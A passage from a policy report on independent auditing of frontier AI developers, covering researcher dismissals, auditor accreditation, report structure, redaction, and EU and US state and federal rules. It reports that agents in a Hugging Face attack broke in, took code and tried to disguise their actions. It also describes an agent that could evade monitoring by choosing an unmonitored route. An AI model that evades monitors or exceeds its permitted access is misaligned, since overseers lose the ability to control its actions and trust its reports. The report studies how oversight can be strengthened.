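An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the Journal's first report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

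Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

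OpenAI says all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI declined to discuss the details publicly.

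The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the dismissals followed an investigation into a leak about the design of OpenAI's models. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason they were dismissed. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

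Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence which account is right. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could weaken assessments, because other employees may not know which conversations are safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If ten employees knew about a problem and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of telling an assessor, the assessor would have an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduced each employee's chance of speaking to 5 per cent, the assessor's chance of hearing about the problem would fall to 40 per cent.

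He and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. In the statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and in November it named METR as one of them. Korbak wants companies to give staff clear rules for dealing with assessors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories. An agreement could also name the approved channels and promise that staff won't be penalised for answering honestly within those limits.

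### Who assesses the assessors

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with different tiers and endorsements for specialties such as biology or security. They would have the programme supervised by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. California has already passed laws on standards for such organisations and a registry of evaluators.

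The accounting board is an incomplete model for independent assessment. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse, with power to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. But, as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of this. Companies could also still choose and pay their auditors after the reform. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind both of California's laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess.

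Accreditation could also entrench a few large firms. If it cost $500,000 a year, it would add $10,000 to the cost of each assessment for a consultancy that did 50 a year, and $250,000 for a nonprofit that did two. The nonprofit might have to leave the market even if it were better at finding dangerous behaviour. Charging fees in proportion to income would help, as would accrediting small groups for one specialty instead of the whole field.

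Assessors may also learn to satisfy the overseer instead of finding problems. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An overseer would encourage this by counting completed forms. It would get much better evidence of who is competent by giving assessors programmes with planted faults and repeating a sample of their real tests without warning. Such an overseer would be expensive because it would need skilled staff and its own access.

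Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would make it harder for a developer to reward an auditor with a job offer. But models change every few months, so after a two-year wait, a former developer employee's knowledge would be out of date. A narrower rule could bar people only from assessing their former employer. A former OpenAI researcher could then assess Google, but would have to sell any OpenAI shares or stand aside.

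Finally, assessors need legal protection, since a developer could otherwise threaten to sue over an honest attempt to break its safeguards. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues suggest would cover good-faith work by auditors who follow established best practices. If those practices amounted to a checklist, an assessor who tried something new would not be protected. Protecting assessors from lawsuits over careless passes would also remove one of the few deterrents to leniency, so the safe harbour should cover testing and publishing findings, but not negligence in reaching the verdict.

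## What assessors should report and what regulators receive

Even an independent, competent assessor can write a report that a regulator cannot use. The regulator has to decide whether to order a fix, demand more evidence, hold back a model or do nothing, usually without having seen the systems the report describes. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to share a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A regulator would also need to know what the developer refused to show the assessor, where the two disagree, whether the published version omits anything important, and what would make the conclusions out of date.

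### A weak finding and a usable one

Suppose that assessors have tested how well a developer monitors the AI agents its staff use. Their report might read:

> The developer's monitoring of internal agents is broadly effective. We found some gaps in coverage, which the developer is addressing.

From the same work, they could have given the regulator this:

| What the regulator needs | The usable finding |
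|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal coding agents, 3 to 21 August. Customer products not covered. |
| Standard applied | The developer's own criterion: staff review at least 90 per cent of seriously harmful actions within an hour. |
| Access given and refused | Live access to four of the five routes by which agents reach company systems. The developer refused access to the fifth, used for training research, citing trade secrets. |
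| Resources used | Two assessors for 12 days each; 200 planted harmful actions. |
| Findings | Staff reviewed 152 of the 200 in time (76 per cent). They missed all 40 on the data team's route and caught 152 of the 160 on the other three (95 per cent). |
| Verdict and confidence | Inadequate on the data team's route (very high confidence). Probably meets the criterion on the other three (moderate confidence). No verdict on the fifth. |
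| Disagreement | The developer says the data team's route carries 2 per cent of agent traffic, which puts the overall rate at 93 per cent. The assessors reply that an agent trying to avoid the monitor could choose that route. |
| Redactions | The public version omits the name of the unmonitored route. This does not change the verdict. |
| When the verdict lapses | On any change to the monitor, the agents' software or the list of routes. |
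| Recommendations still open | Turn on the monitor for the data team (promised for 1 September, not done). Let assessors test the fifth route (refused). |

A regulator who read only the weak version could not tell whether the gaps were trivial or when the developer would close them. With the usable version, the regulator could order the developer to turn on the monitor for the data team and to open the fifth route to testing. That version also suggests that the developer doesn't need a new monitor, because the existing one works on the routes where it runs. The margin is small even on those routes, since the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 90 to 97 per cent when the monitor caught 152 of 160.

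The disagreement is useful to the regulator because both sides' figures are right. If the catch rate is 95 per cent for 98 per cent of traffic and zero for the rest, the overall rate is about 93 per cent. The two sides disagree about whether harmful actions would be spread across the routes in the same way as ordinary traffic. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but poor for an agent trying to escape notice, so the regulator can settle the dispute by deciding which of the two cases the criterion is meant to cover.

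An assessor who wanted to stay on good terms with the developer could defend every word of the weak version, because staff did catch nearly everything on three of the four routes, and "broadly effective" fairly describes that. Fixed headings make it harder to be this vague, because a reader will notice if the entry for refused access is blank.

### Publication, redaction and escalation

Usable findings contain information that could help an attacker, so regulators and the public may need different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summarised or redacted ones to everyone else.

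Charnock and colleagues consider four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the scope, the findings and the evidence for them, the main limitations, and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer would see each report before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors. It could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the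 others.

These limits are stricter than those in some recent agreements. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Labeling a redaction only as material or immaterial may still give readers too little information. Readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, know what METR concluded but cannot check much of the evidence. If a redaction instead removed a finding that conflicted with the conclusion, readers would be worse off, because they would not know there was anything to check. The assessor should explain which part of the reasoning a redaction affects.

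Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block a report but would still have to disclose that the assessment took place. This could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but it would distort what the public sees. Suppose four of ten assessments are unfavourable and developers block three of them. Six of the seven published reports, or 86 per cent, would then be favourable, compared with 60 per cent of all the assessments. Because developers must announce every assessment, a careful reader could still notice that three reports are missing and suspect that they were unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a firmer rule, under which developers could not block publication of the findings.

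Even prompt quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency. A problem that is equally likely to arise at any point in a 13-week quarter will go unreported for six and a half weeks on average, and longer if the developer takes a month to review the draft. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took its code in less than a week. Assessors therefore need a faster way to reach people who can act.

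Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first take concerns to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, which could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. If that body also failed to act, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body in a largely unredacted report. METR's pilot at Anthropic appears to have had no formal procedure like this. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it, but METR's account does not describe what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused.

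The paper does not specify which findings should trigger escalation. The parties could agree on some triggers in advance, such as finding that a safeguard the developer relies on is switched off, or that staff have given the assessor false information. A time limit would also help, because if the senior employee had not acted within, say, five working days, the assessor could go to the board without arguing about whether the response was good enough. An assessor who visits once a year may never learn that the developer did nothing, which is another reason to prefer continuous access.

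### Leaks, candour and false comfort

Publishing details of a weakness before the developer has fixed it could help someone exploit it. But if developers can withhold those details for as long as the weakness exists, they can keep it out of public view by never fixing it. To avoid both problems, the assessor could send the full finding to the regulator at once and publish it after 90 days, or sooner if the developer fixes the weakness. Some findings, such as a method for getting weapons instructions out of a model, may have to stay confidential for much longer, but the assessor can still publish how serious they are and whether they remain unresolved.

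The effect on candour is harder to manage. Employees may say less if they expect their words to reach a government, and courts can sometimes force developers to hand over documents they have shared with an assessor. Charnock and colleagues treat reporting to government as a later step because they accept that the prospect of it may put developers off voluntary assessments. They also want individual evaluators to keep their legal right to report serious wrongdoing, regardless of any confidentiality agreements.

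Assessors can make employees less hesitant to speak by reporting what systems did without identifying who told the assessors where to look. In the monitoring example, an engineer might have mentioned the data team's route, but the report can prove the point with the 40 missed actions and leave out the engineer's name. This won't work when the only evidence is what people said, as it may be when staff feel pressure to approve a release. Even then, a regulator would probably gain more from receiving a report based on interviews in which some employees were hesitant than from a very frank report that stayed inside the company.

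The strongest objection to publishing very little is that it can give false comfort. A bare statement that outsiders visited a developer can sound like an endorsement, even if they found serious problems. Summaries can also mislead by leaving things out. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to omit a near miss that revealed an important weakness, because nobody was hurt. Detailed reports make this less likely, but only if someone reads them. Six developers reporting every quarter would produce 24 reports a year. If each took an expert two weeks to check properly, a regulator would need about one full-time expert just to check them, and more people to follow up.

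### What the EU's AI Office receives

Under Commitment 7 of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. A regulator needs much the same information from an assessor, including the conditions under which the assessor's verdict would no longer hold.

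The developer writes the Model Report and must include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, or explain why it used no external evaluators. These evaluators test the model, but the Code does not require them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office therefore receives the developer's judgement on adequacy along with outsiders' test results, and has to work out for itself whether the results support the judgement.

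Developers must update the report if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The public may get much less, because developers have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement in the Hugging Face attack on 19–20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired around 25 July, 12 days after the intrusion ended. Most of the agents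 in the attack ran on an internal research model, and a developer could argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has not put on the market.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the Code. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission asked its experts whether a developer's mitigations were sufficient, they would be making an independent adequacy assessment backed by its enforcement powers, but it does not have to order one for each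 model.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law covers a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million.

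California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither law requires an independent audit of the developer's compliance. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover assessors, through standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators.

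Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

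The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include following the developer's own framework, which must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The auditor has to check whether the developer carried out the review it described, but does not have to check whether the developer reached the right answer, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework should pass.

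The auditor's report must cover much of what a regulator needs, but not all of it:

| What the regulator needs | What the Illinois audit report must contain |
|---|---|
| Scope and findings | The audit's method, the nature of the information reviewed, and any material deviations from the law |
| Standard and verdict | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" |
| Resources used | The names of the personnel involved, but not how long they spent |
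| Access refused | Nothing specific |
| Confidence | Nothing specific, though the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards |
| Disagreements | The explanation and rationale for any deviation |
| When the verdict lapses | Nothing specific |
| Recommendations | How the developer could improve its compliance, but not which earlier recommendations remain open |

The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which may be the auditor's best opportunity to comment on adequacy. For example, the auditor might find that the person responsible for safety has no power to delay a release. The Act does not stop an auditor from also judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the developer is paying for a compliance audit and has little reason to commission more.

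Illinois also guarantees its regulators only a redacted version of the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access, they are entitled to the report "with redactions". The developer makes those redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full version, and describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, but the Act doesn't provide for the auditor to state whether a redaction matters. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the regulators from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the regulators might obtain some.

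The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only if the agents' attempts to disguise their actions counted as deceiving the developer in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law uses the same definition but allows 15 days for most incidents.

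The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, 100 times the attorney general's maximum for a single violation.

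The next table compares these laws with a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has separate rules for large and very large developers.

| Law or bill | Who assesses | Against what | Who receives the result | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with external evaluators for some tests | The developer's own acceptance criteria | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
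| California SB 53 | The developer | Its own framework | The public; the emergency services office for internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Its own framework | The public and the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | The Act and the developer's framework | The developer, then regulators and the public in redacted form | January 2028 |
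| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | An independent auditor, every year | The developer's framework | The developer, then federal officials, participating states and the public | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time | One year after a licensed verifier is available |

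Only the entry in the last row requires an outsider to judge adequacy, and it is not law. The Code comes closest among the rules in force, but under it the outsider tests the model and the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not close this gap, because it is voluntary. Anthropic says the accord's terms include working with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would not be breaking the law.

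The accord's results are also hard to separate from what the companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in assessors since September, but they had promised to do so more than two weeks before the accord. There is no sign that the accord supplied a common standard for OpenAI's November agreements.

### A federal duty to judge adequacy

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, separates audits of compliance from assessments of adequacy. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed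 by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Its report would have to describe any material limits on that access, the methods used, any weaknesses and the corrective actions needed. The verifier would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the wording first. However, the government might then act on a factual error that the developer could have corrected in a day. The bill would let developers redact the documents they publish themselves but, unlike Illinois, would require an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department.

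Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes this model of licensed verifiers, welcomes the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly argues that the bill can adapt as capabilities and best practices change.

The standard is unusual in that it accepts mitigation if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If a model were expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer would pass with any risk below 5 per cent a year, since 5 per cent of $1 trillion is $50 billion. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would be 50 times stricter.

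One argument for weighing a model's benefits against its risk is that a fixed limit on risk could block a model that would save far more lives than it put at risk. But under the bill's definition, a developer whose model's benefits already outweighed its risk would not have to add a cheap safeguard that halved that risk. The verifier would also have to estimate the economic and medical benefits of a new model, which takes different skills from finding its dangers, and would probably have to rely on the developer's forecasts. The Commerce Department could tighten the definition through its rules on minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

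The bill would also require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

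This is much stronger than anything Charnock and colleagues expect from voluntary agreements, but the trigger is poorly defined. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Under a literal reading, a model that poses a material risk today qualifies even if no harm is near. Verifiers could refer most frontier models, or they could ignore the literal meaning and each set their own threshold.

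The licensing rules could also affect what verifiers write. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective action that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every weakness they can imagine, so that whatever goes wrong is somewhere in the report. If a verifier makes 80 recommendations and only three matter, a regulator may miss those three. The rules could require verifiers to rank their findings and state which ones would change the verdict if left unfixed.

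Incident reporting under the bill would be broader than in Illinois. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. That appears to cover the Hugging Face attack.

None of this is close to taking effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and had recorded no further action by early September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and that voters seem to want action on AI, but that the form of that action is unclear. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it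 would take over part of their work.

The sponsors are also changing how the bill treats state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident reporting obligations on frontier developers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would let more protective state laws survive, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, though the full text was not yet public. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covers a 1 December panel where the head of a technology trade group argued for one national standard, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

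The final wording matters a lot for audits. Under the July version, a federal law passed in 2027 could have displaced the Illinois audit before the first one took place. Under the November version, the Illinois audit would survive only if it counted as more protective, which is doubtful because the federal bill has its own compliance audit. To prepare for a federal law, the Illinois Act lets developers follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, provided those rules require independent audits that are at least as strict.
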